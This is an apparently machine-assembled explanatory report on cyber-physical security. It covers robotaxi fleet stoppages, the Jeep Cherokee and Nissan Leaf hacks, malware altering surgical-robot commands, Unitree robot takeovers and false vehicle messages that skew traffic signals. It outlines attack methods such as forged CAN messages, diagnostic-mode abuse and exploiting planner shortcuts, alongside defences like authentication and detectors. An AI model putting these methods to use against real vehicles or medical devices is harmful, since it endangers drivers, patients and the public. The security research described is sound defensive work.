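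Some of the stops interfered with emergency services. One robotaxi delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, including the one at the substation. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times for a total of more than two and a half hours, most of it on hold, according to SFMTA. A robotaxi also held up a bus or tram for 41 minutes. SFMTA acknowledges that its records were not designed to measure the effect of robotaxis, and that this effect is hard to separate from the blackout's.

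Waymo's account of the cause is also incomplete, because it mentions only the backlog of requests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout disrupted mobile networks too, and discussed the risk of robotaxis losing contact with remote staff. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law and policy, noted that some robotaxis were blocking each other. Answering requests one car at a time may not clear the road in that situation, because one car may have to move before another can.

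Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". That should shorten the queue, but some cars will then cross without a check that Waymo originally thought worthwhile.

### Wuhan: a fleet stops at once

On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on roads across Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The doors opened, but the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes passengers who were afraid to get out because their car had stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road. Local media reported that some passengers were stuck for nearly two hours.

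*萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary published by 凤凰网科技, claims more specifically that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a fallback that stopped them where they were. It also reports several rear-end crashes in which drivers could not avoid the stopped cars. One passenger said customer service had told them there was a network fault, which fits this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

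Baidu had still not published a cause by 5 September, according to 金融科技日报 in *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). By then, the service had partly restarted in Wuhan's suburbs. San Vicente (2026) reported in July, in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*, that China was again authorising robotaxis after a suspension of several months.

If a lost connection was the cause, an obvious fix is to let the car find a safe place to stop without outside help. According to the same commentary, a draft mandatory national standard completed in June requires this kind of local control when communications are unstable or remote assistance fails. The car would then have to judge for itself whether it was safe to move, a judgment the Cruise robotaxi got wrong.

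The company that runs Apollo Go also developed the software that Wan and colleagues tested, but nothing connects their findings to the Wuhan stoppage. Boxes beside a road could not have stopped 100 cars on different roads at about the same time.

### What an attacker could exploit

Nobody has reported an intrusion in any of these three events. The causes of the Cruise crash are well documented, and Waymo has given a plausible explanation for most of the San Francisco stops. The only reason an attack remains possible in Wuhan is that Baidu has not published the cause.

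The events do show that an attacker could cause serious harm without making a car hit anything. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance for 40 minutes, the delay is equally harmful whether the robotaxi is waiting for remote staff or has stopped for a parked bicycle. Wan and colleagues had warned in 2022 that an attacker could make a car stop outside a fire station or on a motorway exit, where a following driver might not be able to brake in time.

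The San Francisco and Wuhan stoppages affected many cars because something the cars shared had failed or become overloaded, so they do not show that it is easy to stop cars with roadside objects. An attacker using such objects can affect only cars that pass them and run software with the relevant flaw. To stop a whole fleet, an attacker would probably have to disrupt its network or remote support, and PlanFuzz does not test those attacks.

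Remote staff could also get a car moving again after it stops for harmless boxes, if they can override its planner. The researchers' simulations did not include remote staff. This help would be least reliable during an emergency like the blackout, when staff are already busy and a blocked street does the most damage.

Wan and colleagues suggest that cars could look for suspicious arrangements of roadside objects. But two boxes that fell off a lorry could stop the same car, so a car that can detect bad intent would still need a planner that can get it past such objects safely.

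## The 2015 Jeep Cherokee hack and the car's own safety checks

A car's internal network carries commands to the brakes and steering, so an intruder who can send messages on it doesn't need roadside boxes or false satellite positions to interfere with the car's driving. Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, showed that they could reach this network in a 2014 Jeep Cherokee through its cellular connection, without touching the car. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles as a result.

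A person drove the Jeep, and its computers only helped with braking, lane keeping and parking. The case matters for self-driving vehicles because the Jeep's control units received forged and genuine messages that contradicted each other, and engineers had designed the units' safety checks to handle faults.

### How control units share messages

A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, that run the brakes, the engine, the door locks and other parts. They exchange data over a Controller Area Network, or CAN. Foster and Koscher note in ;login: (2015) that all modern cars rely on CAN and that the law requires manufacturers to provide a way to connect to it.

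CAN is a broadcast network, so every unit on the wire receives every message and uses the ones it needs. Each message has a label and, in the classic version, up to eight bytes of data. The label identifies the content, such as engine speed, but not the sender. This design is cheap and fast, but any unit can send a message with any label, and the receiver cannot check where it came from.

Some of the Jeep's messages also contain a counter, which goes up with each message, and a checksum, a number calculated from the rest of the data. These reveal missing messages and messages altered by electrical noise, but they do not stop a forger who knows the checksum formula. Valasek and Miller worked out the formula from the software in the Jeep's parking unit, and found that every one-byte checksum they saw on the network used it.

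Researchers had known about the weakness for years. In 2010, a team from two American universities showed that false CAN messages could stop a car's engine and affect its brakes. Critics replied that anyone with access to the wiring could just cut a cable. The team demonstrated remote attacks a year later but did not name the car. When Miller and Valasek controlled a Ford and a Toyota through a wired connection, Toyota answered that the industry was focused on preventing wireless attacks. Miller and Valasek chose the Jeep to test the industry's protection against such attacks.

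### From the entertainment unit to the brakes

The Jeep's entertainment unit, which included the radio and the mobile connection, was wired to both of the car's CAN networks. One linked the brakes, steering and engine, and the other mostly linked comfort features such as the doors and heating.

The researchers first used the mobile connection to take over the unit's main processor. This let them change the radio and track the car, but a separate chip controlled access to the CAN networks. They replaced that chip's software with a version that would send any message they wanted. The chip accepted the new software without checking that it came from the manufacturer. Miller (2019), in *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car*, writes that this check would have made the work so much harder that he doubts they would have continued.

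From there, the researchers could use ordinary messages to operate the turn signals, door locks and rev counter. With diagnostic messages, which mechanics use to test a car, they could also stop the engine or trigger a maintenance function that disabled the brakes. But most control units ignore diagnostic messages when the car is moving faster than about 5 to 10 mph, so these attacks normally worked only at low speed.

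Press accounts of the researchers' highway demonstration are less precise. *Jeep hackers back at Black Hat with new and scarier method* (Fowler, 2016) reports that the researchers shut off the Jeep's engine, while Threatpost reports that they forced it to brake. The engine command in the 2015 paper works only at low speed, so if the Jeep lost power on the highway, the cause was probably something else.

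### When forged and genuine messages conflict

A forged message does not usually stop the genuine ones. While the road ahead is clear, a car's collision-prevention system keeps broadcasting that no braking is needed. If an intruder adds commands to brake, the brake unit receives both the genuine and the forged messages.

The 2010 Toyota Prius acted on whichever message arrived more often. In a hypothetical case where the real system sends 50 messages a second and an intruder sends 200 calling for braking, four out of five messages call for braking, so the car brakes. This rule works well enough for faults, because a few corrupted messages cannot outnumber the good ones, but an intruder can send as many as the network will carry.

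The Jeep's brake unit instead turned off collision prevention when it received contradictory messages, so the forged command failed. Parking assistance also shut down when it received conflicting steering messages, although the wheel could move slightly first.

Turning off a function that seems faulty is sensible when a driver is in control, but it lets an intruder who cannot make the Jeep brake disable its emergency braking. The driver might not notice until a car ahead stops suddenly.

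To steer the Jeep, Valasek and Miller had to stop the parking unit's real messages from contradicting their forged ones. They put the unit into its diagnostic mode, which is designed for repairs and stops its normal messages. The power-steering unit then detected no contradiction, so it followed the forged messages and turned the wheel. The attack still worked only at low speeds, because of the speed limit on diagnostic messages, but could do damage. Miller's 2019 article includes a photograph from one steering test, after which the Jeep had to be towed out of a ditch.

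The speed limit can also fail if a control unit relies on other units to report the car's speed. Valasek and Miller point out that an attacker who could forge the reported speed might get a fast-moving car to accept diagnostic messages. Parking assistance has to turn the wheel a long way, which is reasonably safe at 3 mph. If the parking unit receives a false reading of 3 mph when the car is travelling at 60, the same movement could send the car off the road.

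CAN itself has a check that an attacker can misuse. Each control unit keeps an error score, which generally rises by 8 when the unit fails to send a message and falls by 1 when it succeeds. If the score goes above 255, the unit disconnects itself. The score climbs over time only if more than one message in nine fails, so occasional interference does not disconnect a healthy unit, while a broken unit disconnects before it can block the network. But an attacker can force a healthy unit to disconnect by corrupting its messages. Trend Micro's *Connected Car Vulnerabilities Affect the CAN Standard* describes an attack that exploits the standard itself, so it does not depend on a flaw in one make of car.

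### Steering at speed in 2016

In August 2016 the two researchers showed they could bypass the low-speed limit on the same Jeep. The remote route was closed by then, eWeek reported, so they connected to the car physically. According to Threatpost, they found how to take a control unit offline and replace its software with their own. Once the genuine messages stopped, they could control the steering at high speed.

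Summaries often merge the two studies. Miller's own article describes a remote compromise followed by control of steering and braking "at speed", but the remote steering attack in the 2015 paper was limited to low speeds, and the 2016 work used a physical connection. Control units respond to a CAN message in the same way regardless of how the sender got onto the network. A remote attacker might therefore have been able to control steering and braking at speed before the repair, but the 2016 tests do not prove it.

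### What carries over to cars that steer themselves

A low-speed limit protects a driver-operated car because its computers rarely need to turn the wheel sharply at high speed. But a computer has to control a self-driving car's steering all the time. Valasek and Miller had already noticed the trend toward computer-controlled steering in earlier work, where they could control steering only because carmakers had added automatic parking and lane keeping.

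Switching off in response to conflicting messages is also more dangerous without a driver. If a self-driving car's steering unit rejects all commands at 60 mph, nobody is there to take over. The car needs a second computer that can bring it to a safe stop, preferably over separate wiring. Even then, an intruder could force the car to stop by creating such a conflict, much as a roadside box can.

A self-driving car can check a reported speed against its LiDAR, satellite receiver and inertial unit, as long as an intruder has not gained access to the computer that makes the comparison.

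### The recall

Valasek and Miller first told Fiat Chrysler about a vulnerability in October 2014. The company released a software update on 16 July 2015, and the mobile carrier, Sprint, blocked the long-range route days later. The recall covered 1,416,903 vehicles from the 2013 to 2015 model years, including Ram trucks and several Dodge, Jeep and Chrysler models, according to FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2017).

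In that report, the company said it had not determined that the vulnerability was a legal defect and was recalling the vehicles to protect its customers. But FCA's letter to owners, *RADIO SECURITY VULNERABILITY*, said the company had decided that a safety defect existed. The company also said in the report that exploiting the flaw had required physical access to a vehicle. The researchers needed a Jeep to develop their attack, but they could carry it out without physical access to the victim's car.

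Owners could install the update from a USB drive or have a dealer do it in about half an hour. The company said that after Sprint's block, an attacker would have to be within about 30 metres of the car, and that only the roughly 3 per cent of owners who subscribed to its Wi-Fi hotspot were still at risk. Valasek and Miller say an attacker could also use a small mobile base station near the car, so the number of owners at risk may have been higher.

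The first quarterly report listed 38 per cent of the recalled vehicles as dealt with. By July 2017, the figure had risen to 98.6 per cent, or 1,397,612 vehicles, according to FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). That figure includes vehicles that dealers inspected and found did not need the repair.

The update stopped the entertainment unit from accepting incoming internet connections. That closed the remote route, but the 2016 tests showed that someone who got onto the Jeep's internal network another way could still send false messages.

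### Authenticating messages

Message authentication deals with the forgery itself. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and the sender uses it to calculate a tag for each message:

tag = function of (secret key, message, counter)

The receiver does the same calculation and discards the message if the tags differ. Including the counter prevents an intruder from recording a genuine message and resending it later. An intruder without the key has to guess the tag. A 24-bit tag has about 16.8 million possible values, so at 1,000 random guesses a second, it would take about 4.7 hours on average to get one message accepted. A receiver that counts failed attempts would detect the attack long before that.

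Authentication would have blocked the forged commands if the Jeep's entertainment unit had not held the keys for steering and braking messages. It would not have stopped the intruder from flooding the network or forcing units to disconnect. Authentication also cannot show whether a message is true. An intruder who takes over the unit that processes radar data can make it report an empty road with a valid authentication tag.

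The 2016 attack shows why control units must also check their own software. An intruder who replaces the parking unit's software may be able to use the unit's key to forge commands that the steering unit would accept as authentic. Code signing makes this harder because control units then install only software with the manufacturer's digital signature. According to Miller, Tesla added code signing to a gateway, a device that controls traffic between networks, after researchers from Keen Security Lab reprogrammed one in 2016.

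### Separating the networks

A carmaker can also put the entertainment unit and the steering on different networks, with a gateway between them that passes only approved messages. The 2020 Nissan Leaf had such a gateway, but Evdokimov and Motspan (2025) still turned its steering wheel in *Remote Exploitation of Nissan Leaf*.

The two researchers, from the security company PCAutomotive, broke into the entertainment unit over Bluetooth, which normally worked only if someone in the car had a pairing menu open. They then set up an internet connection that let them get back in from anywhere. As in the Jeep, a separate chip handled CAN messages. This one did check the signature on new software, but the researchers found a bug in the software already running on it and used the bug to send their own messages.

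The gateway blocked many of these messages but let through a range used for diagnostics. One diagnostic command made the driver-assistance unit turn the steering wheel, and others operated the doors, mirrors, wipers, horn and lights. The Leaf had two protections that the Jeep lacked, but both failed because of how the companies had built or configured them. A stricter gateway would have helped, but no gateway can block everything, because driver assistance needs some data to cross between networks.

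SecurityWeek's *Nissan Leaf Hacked for Remote Spying, Physical Takeover* (2025) reports that the researchers could control the steering while the car was moving, but does not give a speed. PCAutomotive reported the flaws in August 2023, and Nissan confirmed them in January 2024. Nissan declined to describe its countermeasures to SecurityWeek, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether the gateway is now stricter.

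### Detecting an intruder

Miller writes that he and Valasek attacked their Jeep hundreds of times and reprogrammed its control units tens of times without the car ever reporting a problem to Chrysler. Evdokimov and Motspan found no intrusion detection on the Leaf's entertainment unit either.

A simple detector measures how often each message arrives and flags abnormal rates, such as a steering message that jumps from its normal 50 times a second to 250. This would catch the flood of messages used against the Prius. It works less well if the intruder silences the real control unit and sends forged messages at the normal rate, although a detector might detect the diagnostic command that silenced the unit. A control unit can also check for messages that only it should be sending, but not after an intruder has taken it offline.

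False alarms are another difficulty. In an invented example, a detector that wrongly flags one message in a million would raise about seven false alarms an hour on a network carrying 2,000 messages a second. Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring several suspicious messages before the car reacts, but this gives an intruder more time.

Miller suggests that a car that detects an attack could warn the driver and disable the features that are easiest to manipulate. This works for a car like the Jeep, but a self-driving car cannot keep driving with its steering disabled.

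### Findings from 2026

PCAutomotive's researchers, now working as PCA Cyber Security, later broke into a Volkswagen ID.4 over Bluetooth. They controlled the heating, wipers and sunroof and recorded a conversation in the car, according to Cybernews' *This Volkswagen EV was hacked to record its driver's conversation*. The functions listed do not include steering or braking, and Volkswagen said safety was never at risk. The company took 18 months to start sending updates to hundreds of thousands of cars.

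Other attackers could avoid the car's internal defences by taking over the carmaker's servers. On 7 November 2026, the researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah published an attack on the customer-account systems of two unnamed carmakers. They got in through an administration page that still had its default password (Mitchell, 2026, *A single admin password could let hackers control connected cars*). They then took over a test account and used the ordinary phone app to unlock a car and start its engine.

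Message authentication inside the car would not have stopped this, because the commands came through the carmaker's own service. Sözcü's *İki otomobil markasında büyük açık* reports that the researchers stopped only an engine they had started themselves. The test therefore does not show that anyone could stop a car in traffic. Both companies fixed the flaws within about two hours of hearing about them. Fixing a server can be much faster than recalling cars, but a flaw there can also expose every connected car at once.

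A Swedish study published in October 2026 suggests that such services are a large part of the problem. The researchers found more than 400 vulnerabilities, according to Boháč in *Hackeři mohou převzít kontrolu nad autem, aniž by se ho dotkli*. More than a third came from external apps, websites and cloud services, McRae (2026) reports in *Your car's smartest features are opening doors for hackers*. That share only weakly supports the claim in Göteborgs universitet's *Uppkopplade bilar sårbara för hackerattacker* that the weak points have moved out of the car and into these services, and the Leaf findings show that serious flaws remain inside cars. The total also does not show how many of the flaws would let an attacker reach the brakes or steering.

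### Has anyone caused a crash this way?

There is no publicly documented case of someone maliciously causing a crash by remotely breaking into a car's internal network. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler said it knew of no injuries or accidents related to the flaw, according to Canadian Manufacturing's *Fiat Chrysler recalls 1.4M vehicles due to hacking vulnerability*. Researchers carried out all the attacks on the Jeep, Leaf and ID.4.

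The lack of known cases is reassuring, given that researchers have been publishing such attacks since 2010, but it would be stronger evidence if cars reliably recorded intrusions. Miller describes the Jeep attack as nearly invisible to the driver and says it left almost no forensic evidence. If a forged message had caused a crash, investigators might have blamed a fault or the driver.

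## Altered commands inside a surgical robot

Forged messages on a car's internal network usually conflict with genuine ones. Malware on a robot's control computer can avoid that conflict by changing the genuine command. If it changes the command after the software's safety check, no later step checks the new value.

Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues used malware to alter commands inside the RAVEN II, a research robot for remote surgery (*Targeted Attacks on Teleoperated Surgical Robots*, 2016). The altered commands made the robot's arms jump by a few millimetres within a few milliseconds. In a few cases the jump broke the cables that drive the arms. The experiments involved no patients.

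### From the surgeon's hand to the motor

The surgeon sits at a console, watches video from inside the patient and moves a pair of hand controls. The console sends each small movement over a network to the control software, which repeats the same steps every millisecond.

The software reads the encoders, which measure how far each motor has turned, and calculates the instrument's position. It adds the surgeon's movement to find the instrument's next position, then calculates the joint and motor positions needed to reach it. A controller sets a torque for each motor based on the difference between its current and desired positions. The software checks the torque commands against fixed limits, then sends them over USB to an interface board, which passes them to the motors.

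A separate safety processor controls the brakes. The software sends it a regular signal to show that nothing is wrong. If the software finds an unsafe command, it stops the signal, and the processor puts the robot into an emergency stop. The brakes are also on whenever the surgeon's foot is off a pedal.

The interface board carries out any command it receives, without confirming that the command matches the one the software approved. Programmers call this a gap between time of check and time of use. The software's check can catch a torque the software miscalculated, but not one that changes on the way to the board.

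### How the malware chose its moment

The team assumed that the attacker already had access to the control computer. The malware ran on that computer and intercepted the data that the control program sent to the interface board. It needed only an ordinary user's privileges.

At first, the malware only recorded data. The data was not encrypted, and the team compared several sessions to work out which part of it changed with the robot's state. The malware could then leave the commands unchanged until the surgeon pressed the pedal that releases the brakes. It then replaced part of a motor command with a different value in a valid format. This added about 2.3 microseconds to a 1,000-microsecond cycle, too little to affect the robot's normal running.

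An attacker can tell from the pedal that the robot is active, but not whether the instrument is near an artery. In *Smart Malware that Uses Leaked Control Data of Robotic Applications*, Chung, Li and colleagues later built malware that tracks the same robot's arm movements and uses machine learning to attack at a critical stage of a hypothetical operation.

The 2016 study's weakest claim is that access to a surgical robot's control computer is "quite probable". The hospital intrusions it cites reached devices such as a blood gas analyser and an X-ray machine. Its closest evidence about surgical robots is a report that their protective firewalls could crash during vulnerability scans.

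### The jump and the emergency stop

An instrument that jumps about 3 millimetres in 3 milliseconds is moving at about 1 metre per second. Inside a patient, a jump like that could tear or perforate tissue.

The robot went into an emergency stop only after the arm had jumped. Alemzadeh and colleagues do not report how long the stop took, but they explain why it came late. The software had approved a normal command, so the first sign of trouble was the arm's movement. The controller tries to correct unexpected movements, and the existing checks detected the problem only once the error had grown too large to correct.

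That correction also protects the robot against weak attacks. In simulations, small torque errors did not affect the arm's position unless they lasted longer than 64 milliseconds, or 64 control cycles. Larger errors could do damage sooner, and the robot's checks did not detect some that lasted only 2 to 16 milliseconds.

### Attacks on the link to the surgeon

In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) attacked the RAVEN II surgical robot through the network between the console and the robot. They recruited 20 engineering students to move rubber blocks between pegs with the robot while the researchers delayed, dropped or altered the messages. For the three participants whose times the paper lists, the task took an average of 46 seconds without a delay and 310 seconds with one.

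Participants coped surprisingly well with altered commands. They adjusted within 1 to 1.5 seconds even when the researchers completely inverted the movements of the arms, although random mixtures of changes made them drop blocks or trigger an emergency stop. They could adjust to the inversion because it was consistent, but a jump that lasts only a few milliseconds is over before anyone can adjust to it.

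Bonaci and colleagues could also take full control from the user by sending forged messages that made the robot treat the genuine ones as out of date. The forged messages still had to pass the software's safety checks, and the robot slowed down or stopped if a command exceeded the limits.

The attacker could also use the stop to disable the robot. A single forged message commanding an unsafe movement halted it, and repeating the message prevented anyone from restarting the robot properly. A surgeon would then have to finish the operation some other way.

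Encryption and authentication would block most of these attacks. Encrypting the data on an ordinary computer used about 3 megabytes of extra memory and no noticeable processor time, but the team doubted that a robot could encrypt all its video fast enough. Neither measure would have stopped the 2016 malware, because it altered commands inside the robot's computer, after any encrypted message from the surgeon would have been decrypted.

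### Why it could pass for an accident

Accidental faults can produce the same jumps. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports 2,146 tests that introduced faults into the RAVEN II's software to imitate bugs, loose cables and failing electronics. Most of the tests had no visible effect or left incomplete records. But a wrong torque value or random errors in the data sent to the motor controllers made both arms jump and broke cables on both. Each cable took almost an hour to repair, so the team repeated these tests only a few times.

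The 2015 study found similar events in reports to the US Food and Drug Administration about the da Vinci, a commercial surgical robot. In one from 2011, an instrument did not follow the surgeon's controls properly and the patient had a small bleed. In another, the surgeon lost control of the robot's arms three and a half hours into an operation on the pancreas, and the team had to switch to open surgery. Alemzadeh and colleagues treat these as malfunctions, not attacks.

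If malware caused a similar event, investigators would find a sudden movement and perhaps a broken cable, both of which could also result from a mechanical failure. *Safety-critical Cyber-physical Attacks* (Lin, Alemzadeh and colleagues, 2016) points out that the physical damage does not reveal how an attacker got in. The malware also ran inside the normal control program, without starting a separate process that a technician might notice.

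Investigators could blame the surgeon or the hardware, depending on where the malware made its change. In a second version of the attack, the team altered the surgeon's movements just after the software received them. A log kept later in the chain would then record the false movement as the surgeon's own. When the malware altered the motor command instead, the same log would show a normal request and an abnormal movement, which suggests a hardware fault. A separate record kept at the console could clear the surgeon in both cases.

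Restarting the robot would not necessarily help. The researchers could set the malware to reload at every restart, so the robot would fail whenever someone pressed the pedal. This would look like a persistent defect to the surgical team.

### Predicting the result of a command

Checking a command against a fixed torque limit doesn't show whether it is safe, because the same torque has different effects depending on the arm's position and speed. A torque that holds the arm up against gravity in one position might throw it sideways in another. The 2016 defence therefore uses a mathematical model of the motors and joints to calculate what each command would do.

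In every cycle, the detector takes the motor command and the arm's current state. From the torque, the masses of the arm's parts and the properties of the motors, the model calculates the acceleration. It then looks one millisecond ahead:

next velocity = current velocity + acceleration × 0.001 seconds

next position = current position + current velocity × 0.001 seconds

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tip of an instrument is moving at 20 millimetres per second, or 0.02 millimetres per cycle. A command that raised its speed to 1,000 millimetres per second would move the tip 1 millimetre in the next cycle. The designers wanted to catch any jump of more than 1 millimetre within 1 to 2 milliseconds, a limit they based on advice from surgeons.

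The detector compares the predicted motor velocity, motor acceleration and joint velocity with limits learned from 600 fault-free runs. It raises an alarm only if all three are outside their limits, because a single abnormal value may reflect an error in the model. The system can then block the command and either hold the arm in its last safe position or trigger an emergency stop.

The model covers only three of the arm's seven joints, the ones that mainly determine the position of the instrument's tip. This helps it run in 0.011 milliseconds on average, about 1 per cent of the control cycle. Its predictions of how far the instrument had been inserted were wrong by 1.3 millimetres on average, more than the jump it was meant to detect. This error matters less because the detector uses the change from one cycle to the next rather than the absolute position.

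The team compared the detector with the RAVEN II's existing checks in 3,286 simulated runs. The table gives the results as percentages.

| Altered data | Method | Dangerous jumps detected | False alarms in harmless runs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's movements | Model | 89.8 | 12.4 | 88.0 |
| Surgeon's movements | Existing checks | 53.3 | 7.7 | 84.6 |
| Motor commands | Model | 99.8 | 11.8 | 92.0 |
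| Motor commands | Existing checks | 81.0 | 4.6 | 90.7 |

The average accuracy of 90 per cent highlighted in the paper's abstract obscures both the model's advantage over the existing checks and its false alarms. The model missed far fewer dangerous jumps than those checks and could catch them before the arm moved, but it flagged about one harmless run in eight as dangerous. Since the runs simulated attacks, the harmless ones were probably attacks too weak to move the arm much, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary surgery could be very different. The existing checks also caught 13 dangerous cases that the model missed, which is a reason to keep both.

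If the detector runs on the same computer as the malware, an intruder may be able to change a command after the detector has approved it, which recreates the original vulnerability. The team therefore recommended putting the detector as close to the motors as possible. The small processor on the RAVEN II's interface board might be too slow to run it, so they suggested separate, trusted hardware, which they did not build.

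Even with a perfect detector, an attacker could interrupt the operation by sending dangerous commands for it to block.

### False readings from the arm

The model also relies on a reading of the arm's current position. If an intruder falsifies that reading, the controller may move a correctly placed instrument out of position, much as a spoofed car steers out of its lane. The commanded motion can be gentle enough to pass the check.

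In *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II*, Zhang, Afroze and colleagues (2026) studied how small a falsification of this kind a monitor can detect. They added false joint positions to recordings from a real RAVEN II and trained a neural network to find them in 227-millisecond windows. The network could detect a sudden false shift equivalent to 0.14 millimetres at the instrument's tip. A shift that built up gradually across the window had to reach 1.3 millimetres to be detected, more than the 1 millimetre the team considered clinically acceptable.

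These figures are less useful than they sound. They mean that when the network compared an altered window with a clean one, it scored the altered window higher nine times out of ten. A working monitor has to classify about 15,850 windows an hour, so even rare errors would cause frequent false alarms. When the researchers fixed an alarm rate in advance, they found no workable setting for any type of falsification they tried.

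Very slow changes are even harder to detect because the robot's cables stretch. Over six hours with a 500-gram load, one joint's reported position drifted 0.8 degrees from its true position without any attack. The team devised an hourly test that compares this drift with readings from two other motors, which appear to share the same cable path. The test could detect a false drift of 0.65 millimetres but needed an extra sensor outside the robot's own system. An attacker could evade it by altering both sets of readings consistently, using a relationship between them that anyone can estimate from public data.

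A surgeon watching the video might still notice an instrument drifting out of position. Zhang and colleagues warn that an autonomous robot would not have this backup, though all their recordings came from a human-controlled robot.

### Takeovers of robots on sale

The RAVEN II researchers showed what altered commands can do but assumed the attacker already had access. Recent work on robots from the Chinese company Unitree shows how an attacker can get it. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed UniPwn, a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the flaw gave an attacker within wireless range complete control of the software on two four-legged models, the Go2 and B2, and two humanoids, the G1 and H1. All four share firmware, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-35027*,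 the official vulnerability record, so the flaw affected them all.

Makris and Finisterre said that an infected robot could automatically infect others nearby. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* cautioned that any real spread would depend on how owners configure and update their robots.

On 27 August 2026, researchers disclosed two more ways to take over the G1 EDU, a version of Unitree's G1 humanoid robot. One starts over Bluetooth and reaches the computer that controls the robot's walking, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE, One*. That attack relied partly on Unitree's cloud service, which would unlock a robot's security key for any registered user without checking whether that user owned the robot, according to Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*. Unitree added an ownership check in July 2026, but The Hacker News could not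 confirm that any firmware release fixed the flaws in the robot itself.

Other findings concern spying more than movement. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that the G1 sends sensor data to outside servers without its user's explicit consent. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, describes a backdoor in the older Go1 that allows remote surveillance. The survey also warns buyers not to mistake physical-safety certificates for evidence of security. For example, one robot it covers is certified for use in explosive atmospheres, but that certification does not assess its resistance to hackers.

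These disclosures prove that an intruder can take over a robot. Proving physical harm would also require evidence that the intruder's commands made a robot move dangerously despite any limits in its motors and controllers. The security company Rescana found no sign that criminals or governments had used the August 2026 flaws, and attributed all known use to researchers.

Much like the malware on the RAVEN II, an intruder on the G1's walking computer would still control the software that commands the motors. A model that checks each command could help there too, but the robot would need a different fallback. A surgical arm can brake and hold its position, whereas a humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall on someone nearby.

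## False messages between vehicles and traffic signals

An intruder had to get into the victim's own computers to attack the Jeep or the RAVEN II. A connected vehicle also acts on messages from other people's cars and from roadside equipment, so an attacker can instead send it false data from their own car after tampering with that car.

Researchers have tested false messages on two kinds of system. In one, a traffic signal sets its green times from the positions and speeds that cars report. In the other, known as collaborative or shared perception, cars exchange sensor data so that each can detect objects hidden behind a lorry or a corner.

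### What a signature proves

In the US design, a connected car regularly broadcasts its position and speed in a basic safety message. The car signs each message with a secret key, and receivers check the signature against a certificate that the car received in advance. The check fails if the sender has no valid certificate or if somebody changes the message on the way.

A signature shows which car sent a message and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the reported position is true. Before the car's radio unit signs a message, the owner can tamper with the unit or feed it false readings from elsewhere in the car. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) calls this an insider attack, because the sender has valid credentials and the false message passes verification. Authentication inside a car also doesn't show that a message's contents are true.

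A car with a faulty or spoofed satellite receiver will also sign and broadcast a wrong position, even though nobody in it means any harm.

### How one late car holds a green light

*Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) examined I-SIG, a signal-control system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. In tests at real junctions in Arizona and California, I-SIG had cut total vehicle delay by 26.6 per cent.

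I-SIG estimates when each approaching car will reach the stop line and which green light it needs. It then searches for the order and length of green lights that minimize total delay. More than 100 vehicles are typically approaching a junction, so a single car should have little influence on the plan.

It had a great deal of influence because I-SIG, by default, planned only two stages ahead, a shortcut that gave each direction of traffic one green light in the plan. The software first looked for plans that left the fewest cars unserved, then compared the delays of those plans. If a car was due to arrive very late, the plan had to keep its light green until it came or the light reached its maximum time.

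If one fake late-arriving car extends a green light by 15 seconds while 20 vehicles wait on the other road, it adds 15 × 20 = 300 vehicle-seconds of delay. Making that car wait for its next green would typically have added only 20 to 50 seconds of delay, so a planner that could schedule a second green would usually have done that.

The developers limited planning to two stages because the software has to finish within the shortest permitted green, usually 5 to 7 seconds. Planning two stages took about 1.2 seconds on their roadside computer, and planning three took more than 3 seconds, which they considered too risky. Without an attacker, two-stage planning caused only 6.5 per cent more delay than five-stage planning.

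Chen and colleagues took 873 snapshots of simulated traffic and tried every combination of arrival time and direction that one false car could report. The most damaging combination increased total delay in 99.9 per cent of the snapshots, by 68.1 per cent on average. If I-SIG normally reduces delay to 73.4 per cent of what it would be without the system, a 68.1 per cent increase raises it to about 123 per cent, leaving drivers worse off than with no system. With five-stage planning, the average increase fell to 11.5 per cent.

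### Inventing a whole queue

I-SIG has a second weakness when fewer than 95 per cent of cars broadcast their positions, because it then estimates where the others are. In each lane, it finds the stopped car broadcasting from furthest back and assumes that a queue fills the road ahead of it, with one vehicle every 6.56 metres.

If an attacker's car falsely reports that it is stopped 200 metres back in an empty lane, the traffic signal software adds about 30 nonexistent vehicles to its count. It then gives them green time that real drivers on the other approaches need.

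For a more realistic test, the team filmed a real junction for an hour, counted the traffic and reproduced it in a simulator. One car, which could be parked at a nearby petrol station, sent a false report every time the signal made a plan. The attacker had only a laptop's computing power and about five seconds to choose each report. The table shows the average percentage increase in total delay.

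| Share of cars reporting | Two-stage planning, late arrival | Five-stage planning, best available attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7 | 4.8 |
| 75% | 61.7 | 181.6 |
| 50% | 64.2 | 193.3 |
| 25% | 46.2 | 133.2 |

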